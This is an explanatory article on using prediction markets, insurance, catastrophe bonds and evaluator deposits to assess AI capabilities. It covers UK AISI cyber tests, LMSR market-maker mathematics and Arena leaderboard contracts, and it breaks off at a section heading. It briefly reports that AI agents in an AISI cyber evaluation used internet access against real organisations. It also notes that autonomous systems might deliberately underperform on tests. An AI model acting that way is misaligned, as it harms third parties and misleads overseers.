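# Market-based evaluation of AI capabilities and risks

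## Periodic testing, and what money at risk would add

Market-based evaluation of artificial intelligence uses arrangements in which people or firms lose money if they are wrong about an AI system. The prices they accept then serve as estimates of what the system can do or what harm it may cause. Four arrangements fit this description. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs. An insurer pays when a customer suffers a covered loss. An evaluator who tests AI systems can post a deposit and forfeit it if someone shows the finding to be wrong or dishonest.

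Governments and developers now evaluate AI mainly by testing a model, often around the time of its release, and acting on the result. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can carry out long tasks as "agents" when other software lets them run commands and use tools. Their developers do not program in particular abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that developers therefore learn what a system can do only by testing it, and that testing does not always reveal it.

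### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when someone tries hard to make it perform a task. Evaluators cannot test dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a biological weapon, by letting the real act happen. Barnett and Thiergart divide the usual procedure into four steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, used much the same procedure in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic.

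1. The evaluators name a way in which the system could cause harm. Here, an attacker who already has a foothold in a company's network directs the model to take over the rest of it.
2. They build a stand-in task. AISI used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for an estimated 20 hours.
3. They try to make the model do the task, which specialists call elicitation. AISI gave the model ten attempts and up to 100 million tokens for each. (A token is a fragment of text, and a limit on tokens is a limit on how much computing the model may spend.) The model completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps.
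4. They draw a conclusion, which should lead to some action if the result is bad, such as delaying release until the developer has dealt with the risk.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

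A success of this kind is fairly easy to interpret, but a failure is harder. Evaluators usually assume that if they cannot get a model to perform the stand-in task, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this holds only if the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, if anyone able to do the dangerous thing could also do the stand-in task, and if the evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. They think the assumption may be defensible for misuse by people, since evaluators can give themselves advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They see no way at present to justify it for a system that acts on its own, because such a system might find a route that no human considered, or deliberately underperform.

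A little probability makes the assumption easier to inspect. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let β be the chance that the test misses an ability that is there. If a model without the ability never passes, the probability that a model has the ability even though it failed is

πβ / (πβ + 1 − π).

Treating a failed test as proof that a capability is absent assumes that β, the chance that the test misses a capability the model has, is zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that π, the probability before the test that the model has the capability, is 30%. A failed test lowers that probability to about 4% if β is 10%, but only to about 18% if β is 50%. The four steps do not require anyone to estimate β.

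β depends partly on chance. A model that succeeds in one run out of five will fail ten runs in a row about one time in nine. The computing budget probably matters more. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* described runs of the same models on the same tasks with progressively larger budgets. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On a set of shorter hacking tasks, one recent model could do work that takes a human expert about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens per task, and work that takes an expert about four hours when it had 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have reported a much weaker model.

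Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. In December 2026 AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a simulated network with much stronger defences than The Last Ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But a misconfigured router had let the models reach protected services from a better starting position than AISI intended, and no security staff were watching the network.

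### Who tests, and when

In central periodic testing, one official body tests AI systems at set times, and its results stand until the next test. The main example is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 systems.

AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI presents itself as a contributor of expertise that does not seek to mandate requirements. The developer therefore largely decides what happens after a worrying result.

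The arrangement came under strain in September 2026. Politico, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

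AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is still the fullest account of the institute's approach to timing. AISI concentrates on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and tests some before release and some after. Because a developer about to launch a product will not wait long, the institute planned three levels of effort. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something surprising, staff spend another week or two testing the model by hand. If the model shows a large jump in ability, AISI brings in outside specialists and sometimes runs experiments with human users, which can take several weeks. To save time, AISI writes and approves its experiments and even a draft of the report before it receives the model.

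Good testing also depends on what the developer provides. AISI asks for a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, the means to train it further on particular tasks ("fine-tuning"), and regular discussions with the developer's own evaluators. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI acknowledged that it often had no access to fine-tuning and might be underestimating the most that models can do.

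AISI publishes only some of its findings. Its 2025 trends report gave combined results without naming models or companies, and left out the methods behind the highest-risk tests to prevent misuse. In 2026 AISI published posts about named models in months including April, July and September, but on no fixed schedule. It does not present these posts as safety certificates, and in 2024 it judged the science too immature for certification.

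Testing can stop. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. It suspended its highest-risk cyber tests, and at the start of October it reported that it could resume most of its evaluation work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### Why a test result goes out of date

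A test result describes one version of a model, with particular software around it and a particular budget, on the day of the test. The version, software and budget can all change while the model's name stays the same.

Mythos Preview is the clearest case. In April it could not complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a later version of the model had solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The later version also solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three for the earlier version. That difference could easily be luck, but no model had solved Cooling Tower before. The research organisation Epoch AI traced part of a public disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to some people using the earlier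 version's results.

Outsiders can also improve a model after release, without changing the model itself, by building a "scaffold", software that lets it use tools, break a task into parts and recover from errors. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40% over a minimal set-up, according to AISI's trends report, though the gap has since shown signs of closing. New ways of prompting a model or getting round its safeguards have a similar effect. So do falling prices, because a use of the model that only a government laboratory can afford this year may be affordable to a criminal next year.

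Wider use changes the risk even when the ability stays the same. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and modify. Help Net Security reported that, after the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months, and advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

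AISI's own figures give a rough idea of how quickly an assessment of the whole field goes out of date. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a six-month-old figure for the best models is too low by a factor of about 2.4. An estimate three months earlier had put the doubling time at eight months, and two models soon did better than either estimate predicted.

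AISI would ideally retest a model when it gains new tools or further training, or when outsiders find better ways to use it. Nobody has settled how large a change should trigger a retest, and the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy listed this among the field's open questions in a 2025 call for research proposals.

### Capital at risk

Capital at risk is money that a person or firm loses if its assessment turns out wrong. All four arrangements are based on the idea that someone with capital at risk has to settle on an estimate and has a reason to revise it when the facts change.

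Expected loss connects money to probability estimates. It is the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size, summed over all possible losses. The figures in the following examples are invented. An insurer who sees a 1% chance of having to pay $10 million in a year expects to lose $100,000 and will want a premium of at least that. An evaluator who posts $1 million behind a finding and thinks there is a 3% chance of forfeiting it has an expected loss of $30,000 and should refuse the job if it pays less, so the evaluator now has to think about β. A market trader who pays 20 cents for a contract worth $1 if an event happens presumably believes the event is at least 20% likely.

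Prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk, however. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a standard formula for the value of a risky position, E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the average outcome, σ(X) measures how widely outcomes vary and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. For the illustrative insurer, σ is about $995,000. Even a modest λ of 0.1 would raise the lowest acceptable premium from $100,000 to almost $200,000, before any allowance for running costs or profit. Dividing that premium by the sum insured would give a risk of about 2%, when the insurer believed it to be 1%.

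| Arrangement | Who puts up money | What event costs them the money | What number the public can read | How often that number can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Traders on both sides, and anyone who subsidises the market | The contract settles against the side they hold | The contract's price, between $0 and $1 | With every trade |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors who buy the bond | A disaster meets the bond's written trigger before the bond matures | The yield above that of a safe investment | At issue, and afterwards whenever holders trade the bond |
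| Insurance | The insurer, and any reinsurer behind it | A customer suffers a loss that the policy covers | The premium, where the insurer or customer discloses it | Usually once a year, at renewal |
| Evaluator's deposit | The evaluator | Someone shows the finding to be wrong or dishonest | The finding, and the size of the deposit behind it | Whenever the evaluator issues or revises a finding |

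Only the market price can change from minute to minute, and only when people are trading. A premium fixed for a year can become outdated, as a test result can, and is often private. The table shows how these arrangements work in general, and not all of them necessarily exist for AI. Tomei and colleagues, for instance, describe catastrophe bonds as something a society-wide AI incident might lead to.

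The four numbers also measure different things. Insurance and catastrophe bonds pay out on harm, so their prices depend on what a model can do, how many people misuse it, and how well the victims defend themselves. A premium could fall because customers had repaired their software, even as the model became better at hacking. A deposit backing a test finding, or a market contract on a test score, depends more directly on the model's ability, but someone still has to run the test that decides who loses the money.

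## A price from bets: contracts, market makers and subsidies

### One contract, from listing to payment

Suppose an exchange lists an event contract worded "Model X passes test Y by 31 March". Each "Yes" contract pays $1 if the statement proves true and nothing otherwise, and each "No" contract does the reverse. Contracts on the two largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, work in much the same way. Kalshi is an American exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, while Polymarket runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms.

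1. The exchange writes the rules. "Model X" has to mean a particular version with a particular computing budget, since AISI's tests showed that either can decide whether a model succeeds. The rules also name the settlement source, such as a leaderboard or an official report, and say what happens if nobody runs the test. Many questions about AI have no such source.
2. Traders take positions. One pays 40 cents for Yes and another pays 60 cents for No. The exchange holds the combined dollar until it knows the outcome.
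3. Positions change hands. If the price of Yes rises to 55 cents in February, the first trader can sell and keep 15 cents without waiting for the test.
4. The exchange settles the contract and pays the dollar to whoever holds the winning side. On Polymarket anyone can propose the outcome, and the proposal becomes final after two hours if nobody disputes it, as Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, explain. Disputed cases can go to a vote, which takes longer.

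Both exchanges match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose the best offer to buy Yes is 38 cents, and other traders offer to sell 200 contracts at 44 cents and 600 at 47 cents. Newspapers would probably report the midpoint, 41 cents, as a 41% chance. A trader who wants 500 contracts pays 44 cents for the first 200 and 47 cents for the other 300, or $229 in all, and the midpoint rises to 42.5 cents.

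An order book produces a price only if people post offers, and posting an offer risks a loss to a better-informed trader. If an evaluator has just watched Model X pass a practice run, she will gladly buy from anyone offering to sell at 44 cents, and the seller will probably lose money. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe a resulting chicken-and-egg problem, in which traders stay away because there are no other traders. Markets on technical questions about a single AI model seem likely to have this problem.

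### A market maker that always quotes a price

An automated market maker solves this problem by always offering to trade at a price set by a formula. A sponsor has to fund it, because on average it will lose money to traders who have information its prices don't yet reflect. The economist Robin Hanson designed one whose maximum loss the sponsor knows in advance (*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, 2007).

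Hanson started from a way of paying a single forecaster. Under a logarithmic scoring rule the forecaster states a probability r that Model X will pass, and receives b ln r if it does and b ln(1 − r) if it does not. Here ln is the natural logarithm and b is a sum of money that sets the size of the stakes. (These payments are negative, but adding a fixed fee changes nothing that matters.) A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects to receive

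b [p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)],

which is largest when r = p. Honesty therefore pays best, at least for someone who cares only about the average result.

He then let anyone replace the current forecast. The newcomer receives the payment for the new forecast and makes the payment for the old one. A trader who moves the probability of the true outcome from π to p gains b ln(p/π), and loses money if p is lower than π. When many people change the forecast in turn, the payments in between cancel, so the sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts.

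To turn this into a market, let q_i be the number of contracts that traders hold on outcome i, and let C be the running total they have paid. Chen and Pennock set the profit from trading equal to the profit from the scoring rule, which requires q_i − C = b ln p_i for every outcome i. Rearranged, that is p_i = exp((q_i − C)/b). The prices of all the outcomes must add up to 1, and this fixes C:

C(q) = b ln(Σ_j exp(q_j/b))

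p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ_j exp(q_j/b)

This is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The sponsor loses the most if traders push the price of the true outcome to $1. If the market opened with equal prices for n outcomes, that loss is b ln n.

The following table shows an illustrative market with two outcomes and b = $1,000. The market opens at 0.50, so the sponsor can lose at most $693. One trader believes the probability of Yes is 0.80 and buys Yes contracts until the price reaches the level in the first column.

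| Price at which the trader stops | Contracts bought | Total paid | Profit if Model X passes | Expected profit if the true probability is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 405 | $223 | $182 | $101 |
| 0.70 | 847 | $511 | $336 | $167 |
| 0.80 | 1,386 | $916 | $470 | $193 |
| 0.90 | 2,197 | $1,609 | $588 | $148 |

The trader does best by stopping at 0.80, the probability she believes. She pays about 66 cents per contract on average, because each purchase raises the price of the next. Her expected profit of $193 is b times a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For new probabilities p and old probabilities π it is

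D(p‖π) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/π_i).

Here that is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.193. It is zero when the trader agrees with the market, and it grows faster than the disagreement. A trader who puts the probability at 0.60 expects to make only $20.

The sponsor has two choices to make, and the first is the opening price. Hanson advises opening at the sponsor's honest estimate, which minimizes the expected loss but may increase the worst-case loss. If the market on Model X opens at 0.10 and the model passes, the sponsor can lose b ln 10, or $2,303 in this example.

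The other choice is b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. With b = $1,000 and a price of 0.50, about $20 moves the price by one cent, so a single careless trader can distort it. A larger b makes the price steadier but increases the market maker's possible loss. Chen and Pennock prove that if two market makers have the same maximum loss, neither can be harder to move than the other at every price. Compared with one alternative they study, the LMSR is harder to move near 50 cents and easier to move near 0 or $1, which is a drawback for questions about rare, dangerous events, where the prices that matter are all low.

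Some operators avoid the subsidy. In *Building Delphi*, the company Gensyn objects that an LMSR needs someone to absorb its losses, and describes a system that pays winners out of the traders' own pool. The creator of a market can then lose no more than part of an initial deposit. This protects the operator but leaves less money to reward traders who must spend money to learn the answer.

### What a sponsor must pay for a real test

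A profit of $193 might repay an afternoon spent reading about Model X, but not a serious evaluation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an evaluator can run its own version of test Y for $50,000, and that the result would move a fair estimate from 0.50 to either 0.80 or 0.20. Whichever result it gets, the evaluator can trade to the new estimate and expect to gain 0.193 × b. For that gain to cover the $50,000, b must be about $260,000, which makes the sponsor's greatest possible loss about $180,000.

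The sponsor's cost depends heavily on how informative the test is. A better test that moved the estimate to 0.95 or 0.05 would need a b of about $101,000, and the sponsor could lose at most about $70,000. A weak test that moved it to 0.60 or 0.40 would need a b of about $2.5 million, and the sponsor could lose up to $1.7 million. These markets are therefore a very expensive way to gather many weak pieces of evidence.

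The sponsor's loss also depends on when trading stops. If the market closes while the price is still $0.80 or $0.20, the sponsor expects to lose the same $50,000 that the evaluator expects to gain. If trading continues until the official result leaks, someone will push the price to nearly $0 or $1, and the sponsor will lose about $180,000 for certain. The extra $130,000 goes to whoever reads the result first, and the sponsor gets no early warning in return. A sensible sponsor would therefore end trading before anyone runs the deciding test.

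The evaluator faces risks that the averages don't show. To move the price to 0.80, it must buy about 360,000 contracts for about $238,000, and one time in five it loses all of that on top of the cost of the test. It must also trade first, because a second evaluator who ran the same test would find the price already at 0.80 and earn nothing. Each evaluator may therefore hesitate to start.

The sponsor could instead hire an evaluator for $50,000 and get a written report, which a market does not provide. A market makes more sense when the sponsor does not know who could find the answer, or does not trust anyone it could hire. It needs no application process, and on average it pays people only for moving the price in the right direction. But it pays just as much to someone who already knows the answer, such as an employee of the developer.

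Real exchanges have begun to accept subsidies, though not usually in this form. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, an essay on the Empiricrafting blog, proposes that AI companies and philanthropic donors fund markets on AI's abilities and on jobs. The sponsor could post offers on both sides and bear any loss, or pay other traders to post them, which Polymarket already allows. According to the essay, nobody knows how large the sponsorship would have to be. For a single test, the LMSR arithmetic suggests roughly several times the cost of the test.

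### Why the price is not quite the probability

Even in a well-funded market, the price can differ from what traders believe, most simply because of fees. According to River Markets, a site for traders, Kalshi charges 7% × price × (1 − price) to accept a standing offer, or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. At that price, nobody has a reason to buy unless they put the probability above 51.75%, or to bet the other way unless they put it below 48.25%. In a thinly traded order book, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell can be much wider than that.

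Risk aversion has a larger effect. A contract that pays $1 with a probability of 0.80 has a standard deviation σ of 40 cents. Under the formula that Tomei and colleagues use, with λ again at 0.1, a trader subtracts 4 cents and stops buying at 0.76, so the price is lower than the probability the evaluator found. To repay the $50,000 test, b would now have to be about $352,000, and the market maker could lose up to about $244,000. People who fear the event can raise the price by buying Yes as insurance.

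Interest matters most for distant events. At 4.5% a year, a dollar paid in five years is worth about 80 cents today, so if the true chance of Yes is 50%, the Yes and No contracts are each worth about 40 cents. But the exchange collects a full dollar for each pair. If it pays no interest and each contract costs 50 cents, traders who put the probability of Yes between about 38% and 62% won't buy either one.

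Maresca (2026) explains in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that the effect is lopsided at low prices. Take a five-year contract trading at 20 cents. To expect to break even, a Yes buyer, who ties up 20 cents, must think the event is about 25% likely. A No buyer, who ties up 80 cents, must be 99.7% sure it will not happen. The price could therefore stay at 20 cents for years even if most informed people thought the true chance was 5%. In general, interest pushes prices towards the middle.

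Gebele and Matthes give the example of Polymarket's contract against the return of Jesus Christ in 2025, which traded at about 96 cents for months that year. Buyers were earning about 4.2% for locking up their money, and presumably did not believe there was a 4% chance that he would return.

Exchanges have responded by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi started in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 for some long-running markets. Too few long contracts have ended since then to show directly whether interest helps, so Maresca simulated markets with language models as the traders. Lengthening a market from four days to two years raised the pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. An earlier study of the exchange Intrade had found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points for distant events. Unlike real traders, the simulated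 traders all received the same information at both lengths, and they may also be more patient than people, so the result is stronger evidence that interest reduces the error than that the error is small.

### Bets that nobody can collect

Contracts on human extinction have a worse problem, which paying interest cannot fix. A contract that pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity within ten years is worthless to a buyer, whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to pay or be paid, and if it doesn't, the contract pays nothing. A speculator might hope to resell it at a higher price, but the last buyer would have no reason to want it.

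A bet on survival always pays, as far as any living person can tell, so traders will treat No as a safe bond. If the exchange pays interest, they will sell Yes down to the lowest price the rules allow, however great the danger. If it does not, they will want a return of 4.5% a year and will pay at most 64 cents for No. Nobody will pay the other 36 cents for Yes, so there will be no trades. A subsidy does not help, because with an LMSR that opened at 0.50, traders would collect the sponsor's money by betting on survival.

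Disasters that people survive cause a milder version of the same problem. The exchange may fail, or the dollar may buy much less afterwards, so a Yes contract is worth less than the probability of the disaster suggests. One way around this is to bet on earlier and smaller events, such as a model passing a test of dangerous capabilities. Somebody must then estimate how much that event raises the risk of extinction, and the market doesn't pay anyone for getting that estimate right.

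Two people who disagree can also reverse the order of payment, so that the pessimist receives money now and repays a larger sum later if the world still exists. At 4.5% interest, someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to take $100 today and repay up to about $173, where an ordinary loan would require $155. The difference is about 1.1 percentage points of interest a year. A lender might well charge at least that much for the ordinary risk of default, so the interest rate would be very weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

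### How accurate real-money markets have been

A market is well calibrated if contracts priced at 70 cents pay off about 70% of the time. Studies also use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

Prices become more accurate as an event approaches. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found this in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 and measured how closely prices clustered around 50 cents. On Kalshi, prices were about right on average in the last hour but too close to 50 cents more than a month ahead, as expected from the argument about interest.

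How well prices matched outcomes depended on the subject as well as the date. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the end had about an 83% chance of paying out. By contrast, weather prices in the last two days were too extreme. Averaged over all prices, the gap between a contract's price and how often such contracts paid out was nearly 12 percentage points for Kalshi's political contracts and between 0.7 and 2.2 points for the other subjects studied, which did not include AI. Le also estimates that about half of the raw variation across subjects, dates and trade sizes is statistical noise.

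Gebele and Matthes measured how accuracy declines with time to resolution in another sample of Polymarket markets. The Brier score was 0.032 in the last 30 days, 0.085 at two to four months and 0.107 at more than six months. The sample makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because it includes only markets in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week, and excludes those that later reversed sharply. Correcting the prices for the cost of locked-up money removed 48% to 88% of the drift in near-certain prices, but improved the scores by less than 1%. Interest therefore explains why a near-certain contract sells for 96 cents, but most of the error in distant forecasts is ordinary uncertainty.

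A contract on a rare and dangerous ability would probably be cheap, and the prices of very cheap contracts deserve special suspicion. Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi contracts below 10 cents won far too rarely for their buyers to break even. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar. At that rate, a 5-cent contract would pay off about 4% of the time. But the margin of error on that loss includes zero. The loss was 6% when every contract counted equally, and it became a gain of 4% when related contracts counted as one event. The result for technology contracts also depended on how the researchers weighted the purchases.

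Using data on 41.6 million Kalshi trades, Bartlett (2026) suggests in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* that the losses came partly from people betting too much on Yes in markets that mostly ended in No. Markets whose traders enjoy betting on dramatic events will tend to overprice the chance of a dramatic AI failure.

Heavier trading makes market prices more accurate, though less reliably than the exchanges' advertising implies. In a 2026 article in the magazine Asterisk, the founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch selected 6,797 of about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket markets as ones that might be useful to people other than gamblers. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, the more heavily traded ones were more accurate, but among shorter ones there was no clear relationship. His company sells AI forecasts that compete with these markets, though not all of his figures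 are unfavorable to them.

Thin markets have produced some bad forecasts. Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 attracted an average of $8,000 each, according to Asterisk. One of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level in the last week of December 2021, a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and cases did pass it. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in the 2024 American elections, markets on individual House seats, which traded on Kalshi for only six days, were less accurate than those on bigger races.

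The markets did well against experts on the bigger races. In the month before the vote, Polymarket had a Brier score of 0.181 in Pennsylvania and Kalshi 0.206, against 0.226 for *The Economist*'s poll-based model. One exchange or the other had the best score in all seven battleground states, but the results in those states were closely linked, so this is closer to one success than seven.

Short-range weather forecasting offers many more trials. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, compared Kalshi's prices for seven American cities with the leading official forecasts. After the first hour of trading, the market's error was about 10% smaller than that of the best public forecast, and the market was more accurate in six of the seven cities. The official forecast later moved towards the market much more than the market moved towards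 the forecast.

Markets did worse in disease forecasting. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, compared Polymarket's prices on influenza hospitalisations with FluSight, a combined forecast from many expert models organised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. FluSight was clearly better, and the best mixture of the two gave the market no weight. On measles, where no such expert forecast exists, simple statistical rules beat the market.

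AI contracts are probably more like the influenza markets than markets on a presidential race. They depend on technical questions that few people follow closely, and the specialists who could answer them may not want to bet. Temperature markets, by contrast, have an official measurement every day, so traders get constant practice.

There is less evidence on how traders compare with practised forecasters who stake no money. Asterisk tried to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Metaculus, a site where people forecast without betting, but found too few questions in common. It concluded that the big exchanges might be more accurate than older methods, but that their operators had not shown this.

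## Markets on AI models that already trade

Polymarket and Kalshi both run a monthly market on who will have the best AI model at the end of the month. Polymarket traders choose a company, while Kalshi traders choose a specific model. DeFi Rate, a site that earns money by referring customers to such exchanges, reports in *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) that trading volume between January and October 2026 was about $143 million on Polymarket's monthly markets and about $10 million on Kalshi's. The exchanges count volume differently, so the comparison is rough. Polymarket's volume peaked in December 2025 and has since fallen by almost 90%.

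| Month | Winner on Polymarket | Polymarket volume | Winner on Kalshi | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | Gemini 3 Pro | $0.47 million |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.23 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | $0.06 million |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2 million | None of the listed models | $1.69 million |
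| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | None of the listed models | $0.10 million |

In July, September and October 2026 every Kalshi contract in this series settled as No, because none of the models Kalshi had listed finished first. A trader who correctly expected Anthropic to lead in July would have won on Polymarket but lost on Kalshi, whichever Claude model she chose.

### How a "best model" contract pays

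Both exchanges settle these markets on Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena or LMArena. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* reproduces Polymarket's rule for the end of the year:

1. At noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026, the exchange looks at the "Rank" column of Arena's text leaderboard, with a setting called "style control" switched off.
2. The contract on the company that owns the highest-ranked model pays $1, and the contracts on the other companies pay nothing.
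3. If models share the top rank, the higher Arena score wins, including any decimals that the page does not display.
4. If the scores are identical too, the company whose name comes first in the alphabet wins, so Google would beat xAI.
5. If the site is down, the market waits until it returns. If Arena closes for good, the exchange uses another source.

Kalshi's monthly contract checks the same leaderboard two hours earlier, so the two contracts could have different winners if the lead changes between 10 a.m. and noon. Kalshi also uses the "Rank (UB)" column, where a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are better by more than the statistical margin of error. Several models can therefore be first at once, and Kalshi breaks the tie by Arena score. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026), a weekly version sold to ordinary investors, lists the next tiebreaks as the number of votes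 and then the earlier release date.

Under the rules in Kalshi's *TOPAI*, another contract pays if a company has the top model on any day before a set date, but a tie does not count. If two companies' models shared first place all year, neither company's contract would pay, though one of them would win every monthly market. Polymarket has changed its rule while keeping its question. In February 2026, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February?*, the highest Arena score decided the market, regardless of rank.

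### What the leaderboard measures

Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) describes how Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, picks the better of two answers from unnamed models, and only then learns which models wrote them. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into scores, and wins over stronger models count for more.

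On Arena's scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is roughly

1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)),

where S_A and S_B are the two scores. On 24 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539, and its sister model Argon had 1,528. By this formula, voters would prefer Carbon's answer about 51.6% of the time. A Kalshi contract on Carbon would pay its full dollar on that margin, and one on Argon would pay nothing.

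A price of 70 cents on Google therefore means roughly a 70% chance that one of Google's models will please the most voters at noon on a certain day. It does not measure how well any model can break into a network or help build a weapon. 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that Polymarket traders in mid-October gave Google 70%, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one of the models that beat AISI's Zero Energy network. An official who used the market to decide which company's models to test first would have put OpenAI near the bottom of the list.

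The leaderboard and other measures disagree even about ordinary usefulness. The release of Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 put Anthropic at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April*. But Kalshi's contracts for April, May and June all went to a version of the older Opus 4.6.

### How a laboratory can climb without a better model

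A laboratory can test many versions of a model and publish only the one that scores best. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had let some companies test models privately and withhold results they disliked. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Arena's operators disputed parts of the study. If, for illustration, all 27 versions were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of about 5 points, the top score would be about 10 points above that version's true level, nearly as much as Carbon's lead over Argon. Later votes would gradually remove this advantage, but a contract settles on a single day and may do so before then.

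A company can also train a model to suit the voters, who often prefer long, friendly and neatly formatted answers. Arena's style control corrects the scores for length and formatting, but both exchanges settle their markets on scores without this correction. In April 2025 Meta took second place with an unreleased version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later entered the table about 30 places lower.

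Data from Arena's contests also helps. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In their experiments, training on such data more than doubled a model's success rate on a related test.

None of this breaks the contracts' rules. Traders who knew of Meta's tuned version would have been right to bet on it, so the price would have been an accurate forecast of a misleading ranking. Kalshi does bar some people from trading on its year-long market, including the leaderboard's own employees, according to Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*

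### Contracts on releases, scores and safety

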